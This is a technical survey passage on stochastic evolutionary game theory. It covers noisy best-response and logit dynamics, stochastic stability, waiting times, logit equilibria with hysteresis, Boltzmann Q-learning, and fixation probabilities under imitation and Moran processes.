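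The two rules can lead to different conventions even when noise stays at a fixed, positive level. Sandholm also calculated the long-run distributions for 100 players with s = 7. When players picked the worse option 5% of the time regardless of payoff, at least 88 of them hunted hare nearly all the time. Under the logit rule with β = 4, all 100 hunted stag virtually all the time.

Probit penalises large losses even more heavily than logit, so it selects stag at lower values of s. Working through Sandholm's formulas gives switching points of about 5.4 for probit, 6 for logit and 8 for uniform mistakes:

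| s | Uniform | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hare | Hare | Hare |
| 5.75 | Hare | Hare | Stag |
| 7 | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| 8.5 | Stag | Stag | Stag |

Sandholm's *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (2010) identifies when the choice of rule makes no difference. A strategy is stochastically dominant if, for every amount a, the range of x over which it beats the other strategy by more than a is at least as large as the range over which the other beats it by more than a. A convention is stochastically stable under every noisy best-response rule if and only if its strategy is stochastically dominant. Risk dominance is a weaker condition in these games because it requires the comparison only at a = 0.

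### Can the right mistakes select anything?

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, objected that these selection results depend on how quickly mistakes disappear in different states. Suppose that a hunter errs with probability ε when six or fewer others hunt stag, and with probability εᵃ when seven or more do. The probability of leaving the hare convention is then of order ε⁷, and the probability of leaving the stag convention is of order ε⁴ᵃ. If a is greater than 7/4, the stag convention becomes harder to leave and is the one that lasts.

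Bergin and Lipman used a similar game and explained why error rates might differ in this way. Players in the worse convention might experiment in the hope of reaching the better one, where everyone already earns the game's highest payoff and has little reason to experiment. Their more general theorem shows that, whatever effect mistakes have on behaviour, suitably chosen error rates that all shrink to zero can select any strict equilibrium, or any mixture of strict equilibria, so allowing any such rates adds nothing to the noise-free model's predictions.

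The speed at which the rates shrink is essential to the theorem. If mistakes near the stag convention are always ten times rarer than mistakes near the hare convention, the limit is the same as with equal rates. For the 11 hunters, though, this factor of ten matters a great deal before the limit:

| Error rate near hare | Error rate near stag | Convention with the higher long-run probability |
|---|---|---|
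| 0.1 | 0.01 | Stag, by 20 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | Hare, by 94 to 1 |

Even when the zero-noise prediction is robust in Bergin and Lipman's sense, it can be wrong for a group whose members make mistakes one time in ten.

One reply is to derive mistakes from a model of choice. Under logit and probit, mistakes also disappear at different speeds in different states, but the payoff lost determines those speeds, so the modeller cannot choose them freely. Bergin and Lipman themselves mention Roger Myerson's earlier argument that mistakes that lose more payoff should become rare faster. If error rates depend only on the payoff lost and never rise with it, Sandholm's theorem applies, and every such rule selects the risk-dominant convention in a game with linear payoffs. Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull instead let players give up some payoff to make fewer mistakes, which also led to risk-dominant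 outcomes in games with two strategies.

These replies hold only if players make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more, which experiments would have to test. They also don't cover experimentation that declines with experience. Bergin and Lipman cite a working paper by Blume in which the mutation rate in a state falls quickly with each visit to that state, and several long-run outcomes are possible again.

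### Many players or little noise

The theory takes both the group size N and the inverse temperature β to infinity, and the order of these limits could matter. Taking β to infinity first describes a group of fixed size that almost never errs. If N goes to infinity first, somebody is always making a mistake, and only the proportions stay predictable. For two-strategy games under noisy best response, Sandholm proves that the answer is the same in either order, and also when N and β grow together.

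Under imitation with mutation, the result can depend on whether the population size N grows first or the mutation rate falls first. In one of Sandholm's examples, based on work by Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, each of two strategies earns more than the other when it is rare, and they earn the same when two thirds of the population play one of them. If N grows at a fixed, low mutation rate, the population stays near that mixture. If the mutation rate falls to zero with N fixed at 100, everyone plays the same strategy almost all the time, although any player would earn more by switching. This happens because the mixture eventually loses one strategy by chance, and only a mutation can bring it back. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) shows that the order stops mattering if each strategy has at least one player who never abandons it.

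The order can matter under the logit rule too when there are more than two strategies. In Miękisz's examples with three strategies on a square lattice, the stochastically stable strategy is also the most profitable for everybody, yet players hardly ever use it if the noise is low but fixed and the lattice is large enough. On a large lattice, any exact arrangement of strategies has a probability close to zero, so the long-run outcome depends on each convention together with all the small departures from it, which the zero-noise comparison ignores.

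### How long the group must wait

At high β, the expected time to leave a convention grows as exp(βC), where C is the cost of the cheapest way out. In a well-mixed population, C is roughly proportional to N, so the waiting time grows exponentially in N as well. For the stag hunt with average payoffs and the logit rule, a group that starts with everyone hunting stag needs this many revisions, on average, before everyone first hunts hare:

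| β | 11 hunters | 21 hunters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 174 |
| 2 | 551 | 2,408 |
| 4 | 1.4 million | 2.7 billion |

If each hunter revises once a day on average, the wait at β = 4 is about 340 years for 11 hunters and 360,000 years for 21. The theory correctly predicts that hare will win in the end, but stag hunting would look permanent to the members of either group. Sandholm (2007) concludes in the survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* that modellers may do better with predictions that depend on history, except in applications with very long time horizons.

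At β = 1 the wait is short, about eight revisions per hunter in both groups. Noise this strong keeps stag hunting from sustaining itself. Even if everyone starts with stag, enough hunters choose hare by mistake to make it the better choice for the rest.

### Neighbours can shorten the wait

Glenn Ellison addressed the problem of long waits by changing who plays with whom. If the hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with their two neighbours, one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make hare the best response, because hare is risk-dominant.

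Suppose everyone hunts stag and one hunter switches to hare by mistake, at a loss of 2. With probability 2/3, one of this hunter's neighbours revises before the hunter does and also switches to hare. Each of the two now has a hare-hunting neighbour, so neither wants to switch back, and hare spreads around the circle by best responses. The total loss needed to leave the stag convention is therefore 2 however many hunters there are, and a larger circle has more places where the first mistake can happen. To leave the hare convention, each new stag hunter at the edge of a stag-hunting stretch loses 1, so the total loss is N + 2.

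According to *Building Stable Conventions*, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network when mistakes are uniform. The network can greatly change how long the group takes to reach that convention without changing which convention lasts.

In some local models, one convention can take over without lasting noise. Blume (1995), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, places players on a square lattice with four neighbours each and lets them revise in random order, always choosing a best response. In the stag hunt from the two-player case, with payoffs of 1, −0.8, 0.9 and 0, hare is the best response when more than one ninth of a player's neighbours hunt hare, so one neighbour in four is enough. Two adjacent hare hunters never switch, and their strategy eventually takes over the whole lattice. A single hare hunter among stag hunters starts this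 takeover with probability 4/5, the chance that one of the four neighbours revises before the hare hunter does.

Here, variety in the starting pattern allows the convention to change, as mistakes do in a well-mixed group. If everyone on Blume's lattice starts with stag, everyone keeps playing it. Blume also finds that without noise, convergence is slower with local interaction than with global interaction, because a strategy has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Local interaction is faster only when a well-mixed group would have to wait for many mistakes at once.

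In 2010, Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi found that under the logit rule at high β, a risk-dominant strategy spreads quickly in networks where most links are short, as between geographical neighbours, and slowly where many links are long. Long links expose each early adopter to many people who still follow the old convention. Gabriel Kreindler and Young later showed that the spread can be fast on any network, whatever its size, if the new strategy has a sufficiently higher payoff than the old one and the noise is strong enough. This agrees with the top row of the table above, where the noise is strong and the wait per hunter barely depends on group size.

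### When several players revise at once

So far, the logit players have revised one at a time. In *The logit-response dynamics*, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer extend the method of path costs to groups in which any set of players may revise at once. The cost of a step is the total payoff that the revising players give up by not choosing best responses to what the others were doing before the step. A step therefore has zero cost if every reviser makes a best response, even when their combined changes produce a result that none of them wanted.

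Penna applies their theorem to a game in which the players are jobs, and each chooses a machine to minimize the load it faces. In a small version, three equal jobs share two machines. In the equilibria, two jobs are on one machine and one is on the other. A job on the busier machine faces a load of 2, which would stay the same if it alone moved. If both jobs on the busier machine move at once, all three end up on the same machine with a load of 3. Each job could then reduce its load by moving alone to the empty machine.

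All eight ways of assigning the jobs are therefore stochastically stable, including the two that put every job on one machine. If each job revises with probability 1/2 at every step, all three jobs are on the same machine 1/13 of the time in the zero-noise limit. When the jobs revise one at a time by the logit rule, that fraction falls to zero.

The game has a potential, so the failure comes entirely from the timing of revisions. Penna proves that when any set of players may revise together, at least one Nash equilibrium is always stochastically stable, but other states can be too. With m machines and many equal jobs, the busiest machine in such a state can carry almost m times the lowest achievable load. When only one job revises at a time, this ratio is at most 1.5, even if the jobs differ in size.

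## Smoothed best response in a very large population: equilibria that appear and vanish with temperature

The time a well-mixed group takes to abandon a convention grows exponentially with its size, so an infinitely large population never abandons one. Random fluctuations average out in such a population, so a deterministic equation describes how the share of players using each strategy changes. The equation omits the rare switches between conventions that determine how a finite group behaves in the very long run, but it shows which conventions can sustain themselves at a given β.

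### The logit dynamic

Suppose each player revises once per unit of time on average, and let xᵢ be the share of players who use option i. In a short time dt, a fraction dt of the population revises. The revisers who were using option i take xᵢ dt away from its share. All the revisers together add Pᵢ(x) dt to it, where Pᵢ(x) is the logit probability of option i at the current shares. So

dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(x) − xᵢ

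In a finite population, the actual shares scatter around the path given by the logit dynamic. If each person chooses between two equally likely options, the share choosing the first typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points in a population of 100, and by about 0.05 points in a population of a million.

The population shares stay constant when xᵢ = Pᵢ(x) for every option, even though individuals keep switching. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced such states as a general solution concept for games in which players choose noisily and expect others to do the same. With the logit rule, such a state is called a logit equilibrium.

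Taking logarithms of the equilibrium condition shows that uᵢ − K ln xᵢ is the same for every option. As *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) points out, a logit equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which option i has an extra payoff of −K ln xᵢ. This bonus is 0.7K for an option that half the population uses and 4.6K for one that 1% uses. It grows without limit as an option becomes rarer, so no option dies out.

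### A critical β of 2

Take the simplest coordination game, in which two players get 1 each if they match and 0 if they don't. Everyone plays against everyone and receives the average payoff. Let m be the share using the first strategy minus the share using the second. The first strategy then earns m more than the second, a reviser picks it with probability 1/[1 + exp(−βm)], and the logit dynamic becomes

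dm/dt = tanh(βm/2) − m

The rest points solve m = tanh(βm/2). An even split, m = 0, is always a solution. Close to it, tanh(βm/2) is about βm/2, so a small majority changes at the rate (β/2 − 1)m. It shrinks if β is below 2 and grows if β is above 2. The growth stops because the tanh curve flattens, which creates two new rest points, one for each convention:

| β | Rest points | Share using the more popular strategy at a stable rest point |
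|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | m = 0 | 50% |
| 2.1 | m = 0 and ±0.37 | 69% |
| 2.5 | m = 0 and ±0.71 | 86% |
| 3 | m = 0 and ±0.86 | 93% |
| 5 | m = 0 and ±0.99 | 99% |

The same equation describes the mean-field model of a magnet, in which every spin responds to the average of all the others. In that model m is the magnetisation, which vanishes above a critical temperature, here K = 1/2. The equation is an approximation for real magnets, because their atoms interact mainly with their neighbours, but it is exact in the limit of a large population where every player meets everyone else.

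Limiting players to a few neighbours raises the critical β. Chance clusters of the minority strategy can survive among neighbours, so a majority lasts only when there is less noise. On the square lattice, the critical β was about 0.88 with payoffs summed over four neighbours, which corresponds to 3.5 with averaged payoffs.

*Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) extends the threshold to any number of options when payoffs change linearly with the shares. If β times a measure of how strongly the shares feed back into payoff differences is below 2, there is only one logit equilibrium, and the population reaches it from any starting point. In the matching game that measure is 1, so the guarantee holds for all β below the true critical value of 2. Standard earlier arguments stopped at β = 1 because they overestimated by a factor of two how sharply logit choices respond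 to payoffs.

### Hysteresis

Now suppose that matching on strategy B pays 1.1 while matching on A still pays 1. The A convention then exists only when β is above about 2.29. Imagine that the population starts there with β = 5, and that β falls slowly to 2.2 and rises back to 5, with enough time at each value for the shares to settle:

| β | Share using A as β falls | Share using A as β rises again |
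|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 4.7% |
| 2.5 | 84.1% | 9.5% |
| 2.3 | 73.5% | 13.0% |
| 2.2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |

As β falls from 2.3 to 2.2, the stable state with an A majority meets an unstable one and both vanish in a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. The only remaining rest point has a B majority. It is still stable when β rises again, so the population stays there. The final share therefore depends on past values of β as well as the present one, which physicists call hysteresis.

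Temporary noise left everyone in this population earning 10% more, but it lowers earnings in the stag hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 3 and 4. The stag convention disappears when β falls below about 1.56, and a population that has moved to hare does not return when β rises again. The groups of 11 and 21 hunters left stag quickly at β = 1, below this threshold, and much more slowly at β = 2, above it.

### The branch that starts at uniform play

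At β = 0 every game has only one logit equilibrium, in which players spread evenly over their options. As β increases, this equilibrium traces a continuous curve called the principal branch. In the game with payoffs 1 and 1.1, the share using B on this curve is 53% at β = 1, 79% at β = 2 and 95% at β = 3, and it approaches 100% as β grows. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game the branch leads to a single Nash equilibrium, so it can be used to select among a game's equilibria. The exactly symmetric matching game is an exception, because its branch splits three ways at β = 2.

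The A convention lies on a separate curve that begins at β = 2.29 and never touches the principal branch. Following the principal branch from β = 0 therefore misses it, although a population could stay there indefinitely. Cianfanelli and Como prove that every strict Nash equilibrium has a curve of stable logit equilibria leading to it once noise is low enough, so an equilibrium off the principal branch is not necessarily fragile.

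Some Nash equilibria are not the limit of any logit equilibria as β grows. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone. But A has a higher payoff than B whenever anyone plays A, so in every logit equilibrium more than half the population plays A, however large β is.

In games with two players and two options each, the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, as Turocy (2005) showed in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*. The same convention was stochastically stable in finite groups, although the argument here follows a curve instead of adding up the payoffs lost through mistakes. The result does not need the logit formula. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) covers any noisy rule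 that depends only on payoff differences and treats players and options alike. Under certain conditions on the payoffs of a coordination game, all such rules connect uniform play to the same Nash equilibrium.

The branch can also bend back, so that following it requires β to fall for a while before rising again. Gambit, a software package for game theory, includes a program that can trace the branch numerically through such bends. A population whose β only rises cannot follow the bend and has to jump to another rest point. Harris, McCallum and Harre (2023), in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, prove that in two-player games with two options each, rest points can appear and vanish only at folds, like the one at β = 2.29, and at cusps, where two folds meet.

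### When the population settles down

In a game with a potential, the logit dynamic always approaches the set of logit equilibria, because potential plus K times entropy, the quantity from the two-player case, rises along every path until the population reaches a rest point. For the matching game, this quantity has a single peak at m = 0 when β is below 2, and a peak at each convention with a valley between them when β is above 2.

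Cianfanelli and Como show that any population game, even one without a potential, has a single logit equilibrium when noise is high enough, and that this equilibrium attracts every starting point. When noise is low enough, every strict Nash equilibrium attracts nearby states. They also find a class of games in which, at every noise level, a single equilibrium attracts every starting point. This class includes some traffic models in which groups of drivers value the roads differently.

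At intermediate values of β, the population may not settle. One of their examples is rock-paper-scissors with a reward for matching, where the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 2 for a tie. At β = 1, the population ends up evenly split among the three options. At β = 5, it ends up near one of the three conventions, depending on where it starts. At β = 2, they found a cycle that attracts nearby paths, so the shares keep rotating. A calculation near the even split shows that it loses stability at β = 1.5. Deviations fade at a fixed rate as players revise, but the reward for matching makes them grow at a rate proportional to β, and above 1.5 the growth is faster than the fading.

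### Revision in rounds

The logit dynamic assumes that players revise a few at a time. If many revise at once, a high β can destabilise even a simple game. Suppose drivers choose between two equal roads every morning, and a driver's payoff is minus the share of drivers on the same road. The gain from choosing the first road is then −m, where m is again the difference between the two shares. Under the logit dynamic, dm/dt = −tanh(βm/2) − m, so traffic converges to an even split at any β.

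If all drivers instead react at once to the previous day's traffic, a difference of m one day becomes −tanh(βm/2) the next. Above β = 2, any small imbalance reverses and grows each day. At β = 3, the traffic settles into a cycle with 93% of drivers on one road one day and 93% on the other the next. When only a fraction r of drivers revises each morning, the even split is stable up to β = 4/r − 2, which is 6 if half of them revise and 38 if a tenth do. Slower revision raises this limit, but for any fixed r the traffic keeps swinging once β exceeds it.

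*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) bases a theory of β on this kind of instability. Players can measure payoffs precisely only while other people's behaviour is stable. So Compte starts at β = 0, raises it in small steps, and stops when repeated simultaneous logit responses no longer converge. The stopping value, β*, depends on the game, whereas most applied work treats β as a trait of the players. Doubling all payoffs halves β* but does not change the predicted behaviour.

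One example has four options. The first three beat each other in a circle, much like rock, paper and scissors, and both players choosing the fourth is the only pure Nash equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each. The result depends on θ, the payoff from playing the first option against the fourth:

| θ | β* | Probability of the fourth option at β* | β at which play becomes stable again |
|---|---|---|---|
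| 0.49 | no limit | 1 | (never unstable) |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.43 | 3.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.62 | 0.34 | 7.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.42 | 0.30 | 29 |

With θ = 0.9, players who started with β above 29 could settle on the Nash equilibrium. Players whose β rises gradually would not reach that range, because their behaviour starts to cycle at β = 2.42 and they stop learning.

Compte finds a similar barrier in a version of the centipede game. Two players each choose an exit date from 1 to 100. The earlier date sets the size of the prize, and whoever exits first gets 70% of it. Each player wants to exit just before the other, which pushes the dates towards the start. But β stops rising at 0.3, where the most profitable date is still 42. At β = 10, the best date falls step by step from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60. When most players exit very early, everyone earns so little that exiting late barely lowers a player's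 payoff. Many players therefore exit late, and waiting becomes worthwhile again.

These barriers depend on everyone revising at once. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would make play more stable and raise β*, as it does for the drivers. The same conflict between precision and stability appears in another family of learning rules. *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (2026) finds that a lower temperature in those rules brings the rest point closer to a Nash equilibrium but can violate the condition that guarantees the rest point is stable.

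### Boltzmann Q-learning

A reinforcement learner has to learn the payoffs by trying the options, whereas the players so far have known them in advance. In Q-learning, the learner keeps an estimate Qᵢ of the payoff from each option i. After choosing option i, it moves Qᵢ a fraction α of the way towards the reward it received. In Boltzmann Q-learning, the learner chooses by the logit rule, using these estimates in place of payoffs. Computer scientists call K the temperature or exploration rate, because a learner with a higher K tries apparently worse options more often.

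Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, derive an equation for the choice probabilities when each update averages over many plays. Each estimate then follows dQᵢ/dt = α(rᵢ − Qᵢ), where rᵢ is the average reward from option i. Under the logit rule, the difference Qᵢ − Qⱼ equals K ln(xᵢ/xⱼ), so

d ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)/dt = αβ[(rᵢ − rⱼ) − K ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)]

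The reward difference alone would give the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a strategy spreads at a rate set by its payoff advantage. The term with K pushes the probabilities back towards uniform choice. At a rest point the two terms cancel, so rᵢ − K ln xᵢ is the same for every option, which is the condition for a logit equilibrium. The learners and the logit population therefore have the same rest points, though they take different paths. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes logit equilibrium as the fixed point of a loop in which learners play each other at a constant temperature.

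Kianercy and Galstyan prove that with two learners and two options each, any positive exploration rate rules out cycles. In matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by mismatching, learners circle the equilibrium forever if they don't explore, but converge to it if they explore even slightly. Coordination games have three rest points at low exploration rates and one at high rates, and the one that remains is normally near the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their formulas again give a critical β of 2 for the matching game.

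A game with a single Nash equilibrium can also have three rest points. In one such game, the first learner has an option that is always better, while the second wants to coordinate. If the first learner explores very little, it mostly chooses the better option and there is one rest point. If it explores more, and the second doesn't explore too much, two further rest points appear, then disappear with still more exploration. These two don't correspond to a Nash equilibrium, so they can't be explained as slightly noisy versions of perfect play.

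Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that in potential games, any number of these learners converge to logit equilibria even if their exploration rates differ. By contrast, when two players revised in turn, unequal β meant that the distribution was no longer exactly Boltzmann. Under the learning equations, the potential plus the sum of the entropies of the players' probabilities, each multiplied by that player's exploration rate, never falls.

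Leonardos and Piliouras then let the exploration rates change over time. In their stag hunt, mutual stag pays 3 each, mutual hare pays 1.5 each, and in a mismatch the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Two learners began near mutual stag with little exploration, explored more for a while, and then stopped exploring. They ended at mutual hare, with half the payoff. If both learners have the same exploration rate K, the state near mutual stag vanishes when K exceeds about 0.36. A large enough rise in one learner's exploration rate is enough to move both away from mutual stag.

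In other games, the same schedule helps learners escape a worse convention and keep the better one, as in the example with payoffs 1 and 1.1. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a period of exploration can raise or lower payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor. When two learners want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the result can depend on when and how much each explores. So the final exploration rate is not enough to predict where learners end up, even when it is zero for all of them.

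Many learners with conflicting interests can have an enormous number of possible end states. Lesmana, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 256 Boltzmann learners, each rewarded for matching some of the others and mismatching the rest, with random strengths. At low temperature, the learners froze into one of a huge number of states that were poor for the group but that no single learner could easily leave. The game has a potential, but the learners don't follow a Boltzmann distribution over its states, because they all update at once and respond to remembered rewards instead of current ones.

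The speed of learning can also affect which equilibrium players reach. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) study learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma who remember the previous round. These learners explore by picking a random action at a fixed rate, as in the mistakes model, so there is no β. For some parameters, they can end up either always defecting or cooperating until someone defects. If they adopt new estimates more gradually, both equilibria remain, but the number of starting points that lead to each changes. This can make cooperation more or less likely, depending on the estimated payoff differences between actions.

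## One mutant in a finite population: imitation at every selection intensity

Imitators cannot bring back a strategy that has disappeared, so in a finite population without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over. Biologists call this fixation. The fixation probability is the chance that a strategy held by one or a few players spreads to everyone.

In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) derived a formula for this probability under the Fermi imitation rule that holds at any β. Earlier formulas for games in finite populations covered only weak selection.

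### Forward and backward steps

Take a well-mixed population of N players, of whom j use strategy A and the rest use B. At each step, a random player looks at another random player and copies them according to the Fermi rule. The number of A players rises by one if a B player copies an A player, which has probability

T⁺ = (j/N) × ((N − j)/N) × 1/[1 + exp(−βΔ)]

where Δ is the payoff of A minus the payoff of B at the current numbers. The probability T⁻ that the number falls by one has the same first two factors, followed by 1/[1 + exp(βΔ)]. These two factors cancel in the ratio of backward to forward steps:

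γ = T⁻/T⁺ = [1 + exp(−βΔ)]/[1 + exp(βΔ)] = exp(−βΔ)

With β = 1 and Δ = 0.5, A gains a player about 1.65 times as often as it loses one. The population size N affects how long we wait for a change but not this ratio, unless Δ depends on N.

### From one mutant to the whole population

Let φⱼ be the probability that A takes over when j players use it, so φ₀ = 0 and φ_N = 1. This probability must equal its own average after one more step. Traulsen and Hauert rearrange that condition into

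φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = γⱼ (φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁)

So each additional A player raises the chance of takeover by γⱼ times as much as the previous one did. The first raises it by φ₁, the second by γ₁φ₁, the third by γ₁γ₂φ₁, and so on. All N increases must add up to 1, which gives

φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_N₋₁)

If A starts with k players, the numerator is the sum of the first k terms of the denominator. The formula is exact. When Δ changes linearly with j, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco also replace the sums with integrals, which gives a short formula whose error shrinks as 1/N². This approximation closely matched their simulations even with 20 players.

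If A's payoff advantage or disadvantage is the same at all frequencies, γ is constant and the sum simplifies to

φ₁ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γᴺ)

With N = 20 and a payoff difference of 0.5 in either direction, a single mutant has these prospects:

| β | Fixation probability, 0.5 advantage | Fixation probability, 0.5 disadvantage | Average steps to take over, if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 760 |
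| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 749 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.00003 | 412 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 5 × 10⁻⁴² | 144 |

At β = 1, a mutant that always earns more still fails about 60% of the time. It is most at risk at the start, since the first change in its numbers eliminates it with probability 0.38. Once it has a few copies, it rarely fails, so a larger population hardly affects its chances. A mutant that earns less is more likely to lose a player than gain one at every change, so its chances shrink as the population grows. Increasing the population from 20 to 100 players leaves the higher-earning mutant's probability of taking over at 0.39, but reduces the lower-earning mutant's from 0.00003 to about 10⁻²².

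The last column applies to mutants with an advantage and to those with a disadvantage of the same size. A disadvantaged mutant rarely takes over, but when it does, it takes just as long on average. Every path from one mutant to 20 has exactly 19 more gains than losses, so reversing the sign of the payoff difference multiplies the probability of every such path by the same factor and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The average wait between changes also stays the same, because T⁺ + T⁻ does not depend on the payoffs.

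This symmetry disappears when the payoff difference depends on the strategies' frequencies. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, found that under weak selection, a mutant whose advantage shrinks as it spreads can need more time to take over than a mutant with no advantage, even if its payoff is higher throughout. Under strong selection, the takeover is fast again.

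### Drift and certainty

At β = 0 ("infinite noise"), every γ equals 1, so imitation reduces to neutral drift. One strategy eventually takes over the whole population, and a strategy that starts with k of the N players does so with probability k/N. Under the logit rule, by contrast, about ten of 20 players would use each strategy at any time, and all 20 would use the same strategy only about twice in a million revisions.

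When β grows without bound, a mutant with a constant advantage is certain to take over. The timing remains random because most steps pair two players with the same strategy. In a population of 20, the takeover takes 142 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 38. Another player first copies the mutant after 21 steps on average.

A mutant that has an advantage only when common is certain to disappear in this limit, even if everyone would earn more if they all switched to its strategy. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, show that copying also causes problems when players get different payoffs from the same action, because a strategy that works well for one player may not suit the player who copies it. They prove an upper bound on cooperation under copying rules, which players can exceed when they evaluate their own options instead.

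### Rare mutations

Now suppose that players occasionally mutate, but so rarely that each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The population is then almost always uniform. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the long-run odds of the two uniform states equal the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. Traulsen and Hauert show that this ratio is a product of the γs, which under the Fermi rule gives

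time with all A / time with all B = exp[β(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N₋₁)]

In the logit example, 11 hunters each received the average payoff from their ten partners. With j stag hunters, a stag hunter earns 0.6j − 4.5 more than a hare hunter, and these differences add up to −12 over j = 1 to 10. Imitators would therefore spend exp(12β) times as long all hunting hare as all hunting stag, compared with exp(11β) for logit players. Both rules favor hunting hare almost equally strongly, although players compare different payoffs under each rule.

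The odds again have a Boltzmann form, with the summed payoff differences in place of minus the energy. But this form holds only because mutations are rare. Without mutation, the population stays in whichever uniform state it reaches first, so it has no such long-run distribution.

### A takeover that nobody would live to see

In the snowdrift game, the better strategy is the one your partner doesn't use. Two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each would like the other to shovel. If the road is worth b = 1 to each driver and clearing it costs c = 0.5, split between them if both shovel, the payoffs are:

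| | Other shovels | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 |

In *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) studied this game with 20 players, each of whom plays everyone else and adds up the payoffs. When j players shovel, the payoff from shovelling minus the payoff from waiting is 9.25 − 0.75j, so the number of shovellers tends to rise when it is 12 or less and fall when it is 13 or more.

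As β grows, a single shoveller becomes almost certain to take over in the end. But the population has to go from about 12 shovellers to 20 while the payoffs push it back at every step. The payoff differences from 13 to 19 shovellers add up to 19.25, so the average time to fixation grows roughly as exp(19.25β). The population is far less likely to lose its last shoveller, because the payoff differences in that direction add up to 52.5.

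At β = 1, a population that starts with one shoveller takes about 6 × 10⁹ steps on average to become uniform, or nine years if each player revised once a second. Traulsen and colleagues give 10⁴² steps for β = 3, but their formula yields about 2 × 10²⁶ at that value and reaches 10⁴² only near β = 5. At the same rate of revision, even 2 × 10²⁶ steps would take about 20 million times the age of the universe. The fixation probability of nearly 1 is correct but of little use, because anyone who watched the population would conclude that shovellers and waiters coexist.

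In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, raising β shortens the average time defectors take to reach fixation. In the snowdrift game, the average poorly predicts how long any one population will take. Traulsen and colleagues simulated 20 players at low β and found that fixation times varied extremely widely. At high β, the times should be close to exponentially distributed. About half of all populations would then reach fixation in less than 70% of the average time, and one in twenty would take more than three times the average.

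### Summed and averaged payoffs

The nine-year figure applies when players add up their payoffs from all 19 partners. If they averaged these payoffs instead, every payoff difference would be 19 times smaller. A β of 1 would then have the same effect as a β of 0.053 with summed payoffs, and the population would become uniform after about 430 steps instead of six billion.

Summing payoffs in a well-mixed population multiplies β by N − 1, so selection is stronger in a bigger population at the same nominal β, which affects how we interpret published values. The 2006 paper, for example, calls β = 0.01 very weak selection. In its prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 1 for a lone cooperator. Summed over partners, these payoffs leave a cooperator among 20 players with 21 less than a defector. At this β, even if half the population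 starts by cooperating, cooperation takes over only 11% of the time, compared with 50% under neutral drift.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) applies the same conversion to a population of 100. When all payoffs are multiplied by 0.01, a mutant takes over with a probability close to the neutral value of 1/100. With the original payoffs, or payoffs ten times as large, unconditional defection resists invasion by all three cooperative strategies in the model.

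If players have different numbers of partners, no single factor converts summed payoffs into average payoffs. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* explains that summing favours well-connected players, because many small payoffs can add up to more than a few large ones. Switching to averages removes this advantage, so it changes who gets copied as well as how strong selection is.

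### The Moran process

Biologists had an older model of takeover, the Moran process from population genetics. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. In the version for games, fitness is

1 − w + w × payoff

where w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. At w = 0, everyone has a fitness of 1 and the population drifts. At w = 1, fitness equals payoff.

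The ratio of backward to forward steps is the fitness of B divided by the fitness of A, which is about 1 − wΔ when w is small. The Fermi ratio exp(−βΔ) is about 1 − βΔ when β is small, so the two processes have the same fixation probabilities under weak selection, with β replacing w. Wu and colleagues show how far this agreement extends to other rules. The agreement also underlies the one-third rule for when selection favours a single mutant. However, Altrock and Traulsen find that neutral fixation takes twice as long under the Fermi rule, because players turn down half the opportunities to copy.

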